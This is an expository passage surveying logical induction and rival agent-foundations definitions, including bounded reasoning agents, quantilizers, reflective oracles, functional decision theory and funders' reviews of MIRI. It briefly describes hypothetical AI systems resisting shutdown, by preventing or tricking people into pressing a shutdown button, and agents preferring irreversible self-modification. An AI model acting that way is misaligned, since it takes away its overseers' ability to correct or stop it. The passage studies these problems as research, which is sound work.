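The same reasoning solves the problem that the omniscient agent fails. The hypothesis "take the 50 cents" always yields the reward it promises, so the agent must earn at least 50 cents on average. The other option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the 50 cents.

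### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's action and receives the reward. The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward.

Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance in each round. In the paper's example, hypothesis i gets 1/(n × i²) dollars in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the average amount paid per round to all hypotheses combined shrinks to zero.

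The agent can't overestimate its rewards for long, because hypotheses can overpay only with money from their allowances. With the example allowances, the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by at most about 1.2 cents a round on average over the first 1,000 rounds.

The construction also covers every hypothesis. A hypothesis that stopped winning auctions would build up its allowance until it could bid everything it promised, and it would then win if its promises were still higher than the agent's estimates. So a hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate wins infinitely often. Whenever it makes such a promise and loses the auction, it must have less money than it promised. Since its total allowance grows without limit, it must have lost nearly all of that allowance by promising too much.

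This agent takes much less computation than the logical induction algorithm, because its auction only has to find the highest bid, whereas the logical induction market maker has to search for prices that no trader can beat. Its hypotheses gain influence by being right about rewards, while traders profit from the reasoner's mistakes. If every hypothesis in the set runs within a given time limit, up to a constant factor, the agent needs that time multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as you like. This extra factor is necessary if the set contains every hypothesis that meets this limit. Otherwise some hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend whichever option the agent was about to reject, and promise $1, and the agent would never test it.

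The agent may still take an extremely long time to learn. With the example allowances, hypothesis number 10 needs more than 10⁴³ rounds to accumulate $1 if it never wins an auction. Oesterheld and colleagues say that you can't use a theory of this kind to decide how to spend ten hours of computing time or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture.

They also prove that when two such agents play a game repeatedly, each eventually earns, on average, at least as much as it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action, whatever the other did. Almost any pattern of play that gives both more than this is possible for some pair of agents. Two of them can therefore learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. But the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, since other pairs can settle on worse patterns.

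The agent passes Garrabrant's two-bill test because the hypothesis "take the $10" always delivers the reward it promises. His coin-toss problem seems to remain. After tails, a hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises 10 points is always right, which pushes the agent away from the policy that averages 57.5 points.

Having the agent randomise its actions would be another way to rescue decisions based on a logical inductor, but Oesterheld and colleagues think that a theory of rationality should not require this. They also object to the usual goal in research on learning from repeated choices, which is to minimise regret, the gap between the reward an agent received and the reward its best option would have given. In one of their examples, the value of both options rises with the probability that the agent picks the first one. An agent that always picks the first receives 0.75 and has a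 regret of 0.25, while an agent that always picks the second receives 0.25 and has no regret, so minimising regret leads to the lower reward.

Logical inductors become coherent in the limit, but BRIAs estimate rewards and need not hold consistent beliefs about mathematics. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version of the theory could restore coherence, and they conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that randomises.

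### Betting on claims that nobody can settle

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) argue in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* that logical induction has three limitations. First, its prices ignore the structure of sentences that begin "for every" or "there is", so the probability of every instance of a general claim can approach 1 while the probability of the claim itself does not. Second, a logical inductor takes a list of axioms as given, so the framework gives no reason to trust them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would like the reason to be that formal theories make a lot of money on the market. Third, they think the framework is hard to extend beyond formal logic.

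One later proposal is a market in which a share's value depends on whether a sentence is true, not on whether it is proved. This is easy for a claim that will be confirmed if it is true, such as "Bob will die", because the share can pay $1 when he does. "Bob is immortal" can never be confirmed this way, so its share can pay $1 at once, on condition that the holder returns the dollar if Bob dies.

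Claims that combine "there is" and "for every" are harder. For example, "there is a number x that is at least as large as every number y" is false, but it always looks true if you check only numbers up to some limit, because the limit itself works as x. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that for sentences with enough alternations between the two, no computable payout rule always converges to $1 on the true ones and $0 on the false ones.

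They therefore use a game that the logician Jaakko Hintikka invented. A Verifier tries to show that the sentence is true, and a Falsifier that it is false. For "there is an x", the Verifier names a finite set of candidates. For "for every y", the Falsifier names a finite set of test cases. When no such phrases remain, a calculation settles who gets the dollar. In the example above, the Falsifier wins by naming a number larger than all of the Verifier's candidates.

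The price of a sentence is what traders will pay to play the Verifier. The traders are polynomial-time programs, as in logical induction, so this market adapts the criterion's form. But the price no longer has to match anyone's probability that the sentence is true, because the Verifier's side of a true sentence may be worth little if no trader can find the right candidates. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh link this to constructivism, the view that you must be able to produce something to show that it exists.

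### Changing your mind without new evidence

Demski has used logical induction to question the rule that you should change your probabilities only by Bayes' theorem. He connects logical induction to radical probabilism, a philosophy that Richard Jeffrey developed for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Jeffrey noticed that you can become 80% sure that a cloth is red by seeing it in dim light, without becoming certain of any statement that would justify exactly 80%. To handle such cases, he proposed a more general rule. If you think that a red cloth is 50% likely to be silk and any other cloth is 10% likely to be, your new probability for silk is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

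Even this rule keeps the 50% and the 10% fixed. If you see what looks like a proof of a famous conjecture, you may not know what you will think of it a week later. The standard Dutch book argument for Bayes' theorem assumes that the bookie knows how you will respond to the evidence. It fails if you don't know that yourself, as is usual for someone who learns by thinking.

Your current probability should still equal your expectation of your future one, and your probabilities should still eventually settle down. In a logical inductor, traders enforce both constraints in the long run. Demski's argument relies directly on the theorems about logical inductors, but it is an interpretation of them, and he concedes that it has not yet produced practical new tools for reasoning.

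Demski also studied how a mathematician who updates by Bayes' theorem can go wrong. Suppose she gives A a probability of 50%, half of it from cases where A is true and B is false. If she learns the theorem "A implies B", she discards those cases, and her probability for A falls to 25/75, or 33%. Demski showed that if her probabilities are computable, someone who tells her only true theorems, in a carefully chosen order, can push her probability for an undecided sentence up and down as often as they like, which he called trolling.

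In 2018 he published a solution by Sam Eisenstat, the "untrollable mathematician". Eisenstat's reasoner treats the theorems she hears as random draws from a fixed distribution over sentences, which limits how far anyone can push her probabilities. They converge to a coherent distribution, as a logical inductor's do, but her method uses no traders and has no guarantee of timely learning.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) adapts the market to forecasting ordinary data. Bayesian forecasting works well if one of its hypotheses describes the whole process that generates the data. Kosoy's forecaster can also use hypotheses that describe only part of the process, such as "every second bit is 0". If the process fits one of the forecaster's partial hypotheses, the forecasts come to agree with that hypothesis. The method uses gamblers with limited budgets, much as the logical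 induction algorithm uses traders.

### Agents that trust their successors

Logical inductors learn to trust their own later prices, but an AI system that rewrites its code or builds a successor needs a broader kind of trust. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski points out that it is easy to trust someone if you can predict everything they will do, but you can't predict each decision of a successor smarter than you. He mentions a limited result about this kind of trust for logical induction.

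Demski's main theorem on the subject, from a 2024 paper with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport called *Understanding Trust*, does not use logical induction. The theorem is that an updateless agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to its best ordinary action, assuming the agent is logically omniscient. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, from January 2026, Demski describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The 2024 paper treats self-modification as a special class of actions that always work as intended, while the follow-up assumes that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation.

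An unsigned and unreviewed manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to remove the assumption of omniscience from tiling, in which an agent approves of successors that reason as it does. The manuscript combines a BRIA with a logical inductor. Wherever the agent had to know the result of its own calculation, the manuscript uses an error term instead. These errors add up without amplifying each other, and each averages out to zero as the agent learns. The manuscript concludes that the amount by which the agent expects some self-modification to beat its best ordinary action also averages out to zero.

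Even if the proof is correct, a guarantee that holds only on average is weak protection. The agent could still prefer to modify itself on rare occasions, and a single irreversible change might do harm. The manuscript also assumes that the agent's choices in different situations are independent in a certain sense. It offers a way to drop this assumption and still reach the best outcome, but the agent then has to explore, which was also the dangerous part of Garrabrant's repair.

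According to his profile on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, Demski plans to return to logical induction in 2026. He will use one logical inductor to represent human progress in science and philosophy and another to represent the progress of AI, and study when one should trust the other.

The existing theorems establish little about this, and two inductors can reach very different limit prices on questions that the axioms do not settle. Demski has said that two inductors should come to trust each other on questions where they get enough feedback, but he was relying on an unpublished theorem. He saw no reason for them to trust each other on undecidable sentences, however long one of them had been thinking. Many philosophical questions also get little feedback, so human progress on them may be the hardest to cover. According to MATS, the research would produce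 advice for AI engineering if it goes well.

### Estimates that come with reasons

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu took a different approach to unproved claims in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They start from the way mathematicians estimate quantities they can't calculate. About one number in 13.8 near a million is prime. If you treat "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" as independent, about one n in 191 should begin a pair of twin primes. But if n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate. Accounting for divisibility by 3 multiplies it by 3/4, and so on. Each argument reveals a connection that the previous estimate ignored.

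A heuristic estimator would be an algorithm that does this in general. It would take a mathematical expression and a list of arguments, much as a proof checker takes a proof, and return an estimate that accounts for those arguments. Christiano and his co-authors listed properties the algorithm should have, found that no existing candidate had all of them, and left open whether such an algorithm exists.

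A logical inductor can't take a particular argument and return the estimate that follows from it. Its prices combine the bets of a vast number of traders, many of which may rely on past patterns without any explanation. Christiano and his colleagues hope to use estimators to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so the reasons behind an estimate matter as much as the estimate.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, a follow-up paper from 2024, argues that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can tell from an argument that its estimate is too low, it should already have raised the estimate. This resembles the requirement that no trader profit from a predictable mistake. The paper does not find an algorithm that meets this ideal, and it demonstrates obstacles to making an estimator accurate on average in two estimation problems.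 Unlike logical induction, heuristic estimators so far have neither a definition nor an algorithm that provably meets it.

### Language models and other people's programs

The work closest to real AI systems tests language models that make forecasts. A forecast is hard to score before the event, but you can check immediately whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and their colleagues generate groups of logically related questions, such as a question and its negation, and ask a model for its probability on each. They then calculate the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the answers.

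They measure the profit with a logarithmic scoring rule. A bettor who changes a probability from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. If a model gives 60% to both a claim and its negation, a bettor who changes both to 50% earns ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.04, whether or not the claim is true. If the model gives 90% to both, the guaranteed profit is about 1.02, 25 times as much.

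Paleka and his colleagues found that models with more consistent answers tended to make more accurate forecasts. They also published a set of questions that will resolve in 2028. Their test measures the size of a Dutch book and does not depend on the logical induction criterion. The test applies to a finite list of answers on a single day, and the criterion guarantees nothing about such a list.

Logical induction also appears in recent work on programs that can read each other's code. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if and only if it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, although each seems to be waiting for the other. PA can prove that if "both cooperate" has a proof in PA, then both programs will find the proof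 and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "both cooperate".

FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, but Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need degrees of confidence instead. He offers logical induction as a precise way to update them while the search for proofs continues. He cites the theory but doesn't build on it, and this part of his survey ends with an open problem about how long the proofs in a bounded version of Löb's theorem have to be.

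The suggestion is reasonable for beliefs about a long series of opponents that an efficient program can list. The criterion allows any price on any given day for a claim about a single unfamiliar opponent. Good beliefs about an opponent also do not guarantee cooperation, since Garrabrant's exploring agent learned to defect against an opponent that was trying to copy it.

No deployed AI system is known to use the logical induction criterion. Programmers have written the algorithm in Python, but only to help people understand it. Some alignment researchers expect practical learning systems to come close enough to meeting the criterion that many of its lessons will apply to them, though they describe this largely as an intuition.

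Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later argued with David Krueger in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that the theory would be more useful if it set upper limits on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do and estimated how much computation a given task requires. They add that a predictive theory of bounded reasoning would make it unnecessary to run machine-learning experiments whose results it could predict. BRIA theory reduces the computation an agent needs in each round, but neither it nor the other work described here estimates how much computation a given task requires.

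## Is this the clearest definition agent foundations has produced?

Since logical induction has no known practical applications yet, its value to alignment research depends mostly on how well it defines good reasoning about unproved claims. MIRI's researchers have published several other formal ideas, some of them much shorter. Five tests help to compare them:

1. Every term has a formal definition.
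2. Somebody has proved that something meets the definition.
3. Properties that people wanted for independent reasons follow from it.
4. People outside the programme accept it or use it.
5. It helps to make AI systems safe.

The logical induction criterion passes the first three, although most of the properties it implies hold only in the long run. Outside acceptance and usefulness for safety are harder to judge.

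### Rivals with complete definitions

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a coauthor of *Logical Induction*, defined the quantilizer to address a problem with AI systems that always take the highest-scoring action. The score may contain mistakes, and a strong search tends to find actions that score well because of them. A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of ordinary actions, such as a record of what human operators do. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by how often the source produces it.

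If q is 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as in the source. So if the operators cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. In general, its expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the source. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including one the designers never wrote down.

The quantilizer theorem covers a single decision made today, unlike any theorem about the accuracy of a logical inductor's prices. But the limit it sets is only as good as the source, and it allows one expected disaster over 10,000 decisions. A quantilizer also takes the score and the source as given, so it leaves open how a system should form beliefs or what goals it should have.

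Benya Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano defined reflective oracles in 2015, for programs that have to predict programs that are predicting them. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. A program could ask the oracle whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer.

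A reflective oracle must answer correctly when the probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. In the example, it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time, without contradiction. The self-referential sentence whose price settles at 50 cents works in much the same way. The proof that reflective oracles exist uses a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem.

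With such an oracle, players who each choose their best response to the others reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied reflective oracles to an old problem in game theory. A player who learns by Bayes' theorem is guaranteed to learn to predict her opponents only if she initially gave their actual strategies some probability, which is hard to arrange when they are also reasoning about her. Reflective oracles provide a large class of strategies that contains every player's best response. However, no program can be a reflective oracle, whereas a computer with enough time and memory could run LIA.

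Garrabrant's finite factored sets, from 2021, concern how to infer which of two things came first. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a sensor reports the weather correctly 90% of the time, whether or not it rains. Each day has four possible outcomes. The questions "did it rain?" and "was the sensor right?" form what Garrabrant calls a factorisation, because each combination of answers picks out exactly one outcome.

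The history of a question is the smallest set of these basic questions whose answers determine its answer. "Did it rain?" is itself a basic question, so its history contains only itself, but you need both answers to know what the sensor reported. The history of the rain is therefore part of the history of the report, which on Garrabrant's definition means that the rain came before the report.

The statistics don't fit the alternative choice of basic questions, "what did the sensor report?" and "was it right?", which would put the report first. The sensor is right equally often in rain and in dry weather, but a report of rain is right only 79% of the time and a report of dry weather 95% of the time. Garrabrant proved that the histories of two questions share no basic question exactly when the two questions are independent in every probability distribution that treats the basic questions as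 independent. Correlations can therefore be evidence about order in time.

This definition is as precise as the logical induction criterion and much easier to work with, because everything in it is finite. However, it provides a language for describing situations and does not set a standard for a reasoner to meet.

FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, is also completely specified. The relevant definition is that of an unexploitable program, one that never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Levine reports a theorem that FairBot is unexploitable if PA proves only true facts about what the programs do. He compares FairBot with CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of its own code. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, but it defects against a program that differs from it only in formatting.

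A program that always defects is also unexploitable, so the definition does not imply cooperation. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would score more by defecting. FairBot is a surprising example of cooperation, but it does not define what playing well means. Researchers outside MIRI have used the idea, and Levine cites work with computer-checked proofs of this kind of cooperation.

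### Rivals with something missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares published functional decision theory in 2017. In Newcomb's problem, their standard example, a very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box beside it contains $1,000, and you can take one box or both. Functional decision theory treats your choice as the output of a mathematical function that the predictor has also computed. If the function outputs "take only the closed box", the predictor will have predicted that, so you should take only the closed box and collect the million.

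The theory compares what would happen under each output the function might give. If the agent is a fixed program, only one output is logically possible, so the theory needs an account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different value. Philosophers call this a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares work through examples in which it seems clear what depends on the function, but they have no general method for deciding this. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in 2019 that there may also be no fact about which function a physical object is computing.

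MIRI hoped that logical induction would help here. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied to reviewers whom Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, had asked to assess MIRI's papers. He considered two copies of a program playing the prisoner's dilemma. It seems right for each copy to reason that if it cooperates, the other will too. But one of the two outputs is impossible, so the program has to assign probabilities to impossible claims. Soares concluded that a theory of logical uncertainty had to come first.

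One reviewer expected better counterfactual reasoning to help with logical uncertainty, rather than the reverse. So far the results fit this view somewhat better. The criterion does not restrict what a reasoner concludes from a premise that PA refutes, and Garrabrant's example of the $5 and $10 bills shows how an agent's beliefs about an action it never takes can mislead it.

Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction. In 2015, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied a simple case, an AI system with a shutdown button. They wanted the system to shut down when somebody pressed the button, and not to try to stop people from pressing the button or trick them into pressing it. They also wanted any successor the system built to behave the same way.

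Armstrong had proposed utility indifference, which roughly means compensating the system for whatever it would lose by being shut down. The system then has no reason to prevent or cause the shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the shutdown button working or to give a successor one. "Corrigibility" found that none of the proposals it examined met all of its requirements, and it left the problem open.

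In an email that Soares appended to his comments, Yudkowsky wrote that Armstrong's first proposal "completely failed to work" but was a large conceptual advance, because people could now see that there was a problem to solve. He thought most of the benefit comes from stating problems clearly enough that others can see they are open. "Corrigibility" has also spread much further among AI safety researchers than "logical inductor" has, even though it has no agreed formal definition.

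| | Are all terms defined? | Does anything meet it? | What follows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction criterion | Yes | Yes, a computable algorithm | Ten other requirements for good reasoning | No useful deadlines |
| Quantilizer | Yes | Yes, trivially | A limit on the expected harm of each decision | Needs a safe source of actions |
| Reflective oracle | Yes | Yes, but no program | Players who can predict each other | Not computable |
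| Finite factored set | Yes | Yes, trivially | Evidence about order in time | Sets no standard for a reasoner |
| FairBot | Yes | It is itself a program | Cooperation with its copies | Doesn't define good play |
| Functional decision theory | No, it needs logical counterfactuals | Only in worked examples | Good results in Newcomb's problem | No general method |
| Corrigibility (2015) | In part | Not among the 2015 proposals | Safe shutdown, if anything met it | No solution in the paper |

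Quantilizers have a better claim than logical induction if the clearest definition is the one that is easiest to state and check. Their definition fits in two sentences, the proof is short, and the guarantee is about harm. Logical induction has the best claim if we judge definitions by how much they explain. Its one condition turned out to imply most of the properties researchers had wanted in a reasoner, and none of the other definitions does anything similar for its own subject.

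### What the reviewers read in 2016

In 2016, Open Philanthropy organised what is still the most thorough outside assessment of agent foundations. It mostly covered work other than logical induction, though people sometimes take it as a judgment on logical induction.

Four technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors, assessed five results that MIRI submitted from the previous 18 months. The foundation's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of their reviews. These cover *Inductive Coherence* and two other papers, one on proof-checking software that can reason about itself and one on learning with unbounded delays.

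Logical induction was the fifth result. MIRI hadn't written it up yet and asked the foundation to keep it confidential, so no outside reviewer saw it. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI's researchers presented it in person to Christiano, one of the advisers, and to Daniel Dewey, who ran the foundation's work on AI risk. Their reviews are not among the nine.

Overall, the foundation judged the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the notable exception of the proof-checking paper. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave MIRI $500,000. MIRI told the foundation that logical induction was more impressive than its earlier work, and the foundation reserved judgment until it could read the paper.

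The reviews are still useful because many of their objections to *Inductive Coherence* also apply to its successor. One outside reviewer saw no reason to think the paper had picked the right properties, and no obvious way for a reasoner to include her prior beliefs. The reviewer also complained that the algorithm takes double-exponential time, suspected that nobody could compute how close an early answer is to its limit, and doubted that the probabilities of independent sentences would mean anything useful.

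Logical induction addresses the first two complaints fairly well. The properties now follow from a single condition, and for any finite set of questions the axioms leave open and any prior over their answers, some inductor has limit prices close to that prior. But this freedom makes the complaint about independent sentences worse, since the criterion gives little reason to prefer one inductor's limits to another's. LIA is also impractically slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can compute deadlines for a logical inductor, as the reviewer suspected.

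Soares was not very troubled by the running time. The best earlier ideals of prediction, such as Solomonoff's, are not computable at all, so he saw a double-exponential algorithm as progress. He also largely agreed with the lukewarm reviews. Before they came in, he had put the chance of an indifferent outside review at 60% for *Inductive Coherence* and 57% for the paper on delays. He wrote afterwards that neither paper was especially compelling by itself, and that the interesting part was how hard it was to combine them.

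One adviser had noticed the same thing. They doubted that *Inductive Coherence* would help with safety, but thought MIRI's difficulty in reconciling its two ideas of good reasoning might be more interesting and "could imagine that panning out". A few months later MIRI published *Logical Induction*, which reconciles them.

### One very positive review

The foundation changed its assessment the next year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives a machine-learning researcher's "very positive review" of logical induction as the first reason for a grant of $3.75 million over three years. It describes the unnamed reviewer as someone interested in AI safety whom the machine-learning community generally, and at least one of the foundation's close advisers, consider outstanding. Until then, the foundation had found nobody with comparable credentials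 who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research.

MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes this passage as a sign that the foundation's opinion of its technical output had improved. That is a fair reading, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one anonymous reviewer, and the foundation did not publish the review, so nobody else can check the arguments. The foundation also gave a larger grant because it had by then made several more grants in the field and worried less that a big one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

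The 2017 page also repeats most of the earlier doubts. The advisers' opinions, on balance, still left the foundation sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But the foundation wrote that it was now more convinced that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy (2019) records a further grant of about $2.65 million over two years, again for general support.

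### Mathematicians and philosophers

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommended the work soon after it appeared, in a news round-up titled *Stuff That's Happened* (Aaronson, 2016). He called the paper sophisticated and hoped it would get the attention it deserved from mathematicians, logicians, economists and AI researchers. He gave it one paragraph, said he could not come close to doing it justice there, and expressed no view on whether it would make AI safer.

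The physicist Matt Leifer replied under Aaronson's post that the paper solves a "pseudo problem". He reads the Dutch book argument as saying that you should refuse a bet if you *believe* it is certain to lose. A mathematician can therefore bet on the Riemann hypothesis without being irrational, because she doesn't know whether it is provable. Likewise, she has to add the probabilities of two claims only if she believes they exclude each other. Leifer thought the paper describes a structure that someone's beliefs might have, and that learning from patterns in mathematics makes sense given that structure. But he did not think every rational person must have such beliefs.

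Another commenter answered that researchers who want to prove things about AI systems need probabilities for sentences in a formal language, whatever ordinary people mean by their bets. Eells's older objection to Hacking also applies to Leifer's rule, which is close to Hacking's, since a reasoner who never looks for contradictions in her beliefs satisfies the rule easily. The logical induction criterion requires more, because she also has to stop losing to efficient traders who notice what she has missed. Leifer could still say that failing to notice something isn't irrational, and no theorem about traders settles whether it is.

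Philosophers of probability have not adopted the criterion as a standard definition. In June 2026, Mercier and colleagues were still looking for a computable probability function that learns logically. They did not cite *Logical Induction*, though they cited Hacking, Garber, and several recent papers on reasoners with limited computing power.

Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned A, and has learned that A implies B, be certain of B. Logical inductors come close to meeting this requirement. If you condition a logical inductor on those two sentences, the result is a logical inductor over a theory that proves B, so its price for B approaches $1. But the price may be far from $1 on any particular day, which Mercier and colleagues might not accept. Their not citing the logical induction criterion is weak evidence that, ten years after its publication, it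 was still easy to miss for people working on almost the same problem.

Levine's September 2026 survey for mathematicians presents the criterion, so the definition has some recognition outside MIRI, mostly from people who already follow work on AI safety. Cryptographers, by contrast, routinely use semantic security.

### Whether it makes AI safer

Open Philanthropy's advisers were most sceptical about the relevance of agent-foundations research. Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus among them that this research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten of those years have passed, and the leading systems are still built with deep learning.

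The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* gave more specific reasons. A system can miss some patterns and still be perfectly safe if it is suitably uncertain about what it can't prove. Meeting the definition also doesn't rule out danger, because a system may be certain of something false today as long as more computing time would correct it. Logical inductors have the same weakness, since their prices can be anything on any finite number of days.

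The adviser's example of better research was work on Q-learning, a common method for training a system by trial and error. The system estimates the reward that each action will lead to and favours the action with the highest estimate. It becomes overconfident because it tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high by luck. Double Q-learning reduces the problem by using one set of estimates to choose the action and a separate set to judge it. This corrects a known flaw in a real system, and engineers can measure the improvement.

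Soares agreed that this was good research, but he expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI's help. He thought he and the advisers really disagreed on two other points. He was more pessimistic than they were about making very capable systems safe without a principled understanding of how they reason, and he thought basic research could more easily influence what kind of advanced AI came first. Deep learning has kept its lead, so the evidence so far is against him on the second point, while the first is still unresolved.

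Soares addressed the objection that real systems will use rules of thumb rather than logic. He replied that a rule of thumb approximates something, and if that thing wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work very well either. This is a reasonable argument for wanting a theory of ideal reasoning, but nobody has shown that logical induction is the ideal that a neural network approximates.

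He also argued, more ambitiously, that the whole problem of AI can be treated as a problem of logical uncertainty. In this argument, a fixed function takes an AI system's next action and returns a number for how good the world will be if the system takes it. Choosing well means finding an action for which that number is large, and the system is uncertain about the function's outputs because it can't compute them.

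The argument explains why logical uncertainty matters to intelligence, but it explains less about why it matters to safety, because better reasoning also helps a system with harmful goals. The adviser had similarly said that *Inductive Coherence* described how strong a reasoner is rather than how safe it is. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* states the aim of this part of the programme as an agent architecture that reliably pursues a set of objectives, and so could be aligned with some goal. At best, a logical inductor could be one component of such an agent.

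*Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* argues that finding a fast approximation might not make logical induction practical. An efficient version might compute each day's prices in a reasonable time and still never complete enough days for the prices to be accurate. The post compares this to a program that runs quickly but is so unreliable that you would have to take a majority vote over an impractical number of runs. It does credit Garrabrant and colleagues with subtler guarantees about the prices on particular days, the theorems on timely learning.

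The logical induction algorithm (LIA) limits each trader's total winnings against it, which partly answers the criticism. Online learning researchers often prove guarantees of this type, which limit a forecaster's total mistakes but not when they happen. LIA's limit is too large to be useful. A faster algorithm with a small limit would answer the criticism, but nobody has published one.

### MIRI's change of direction

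MIRI moved away from this work for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the definition. In 2016 it began a second research agenda on systems built with machine learning. In 2018 Soares announced new research directions and said MIRI would keep most of their results private. In the same update, he praised logical induction as an example of deconfusion. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that this newer work had largely failed, meaning its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Agent-foundations research had continued alongside it, and finite factored sets appeared in 2021.

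In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and they wanted governments to halt development of the most advanced AI systems. Later that year MIRI stopped supporting its agent-foundations team, and some of the team's members continued the work elsewhere.
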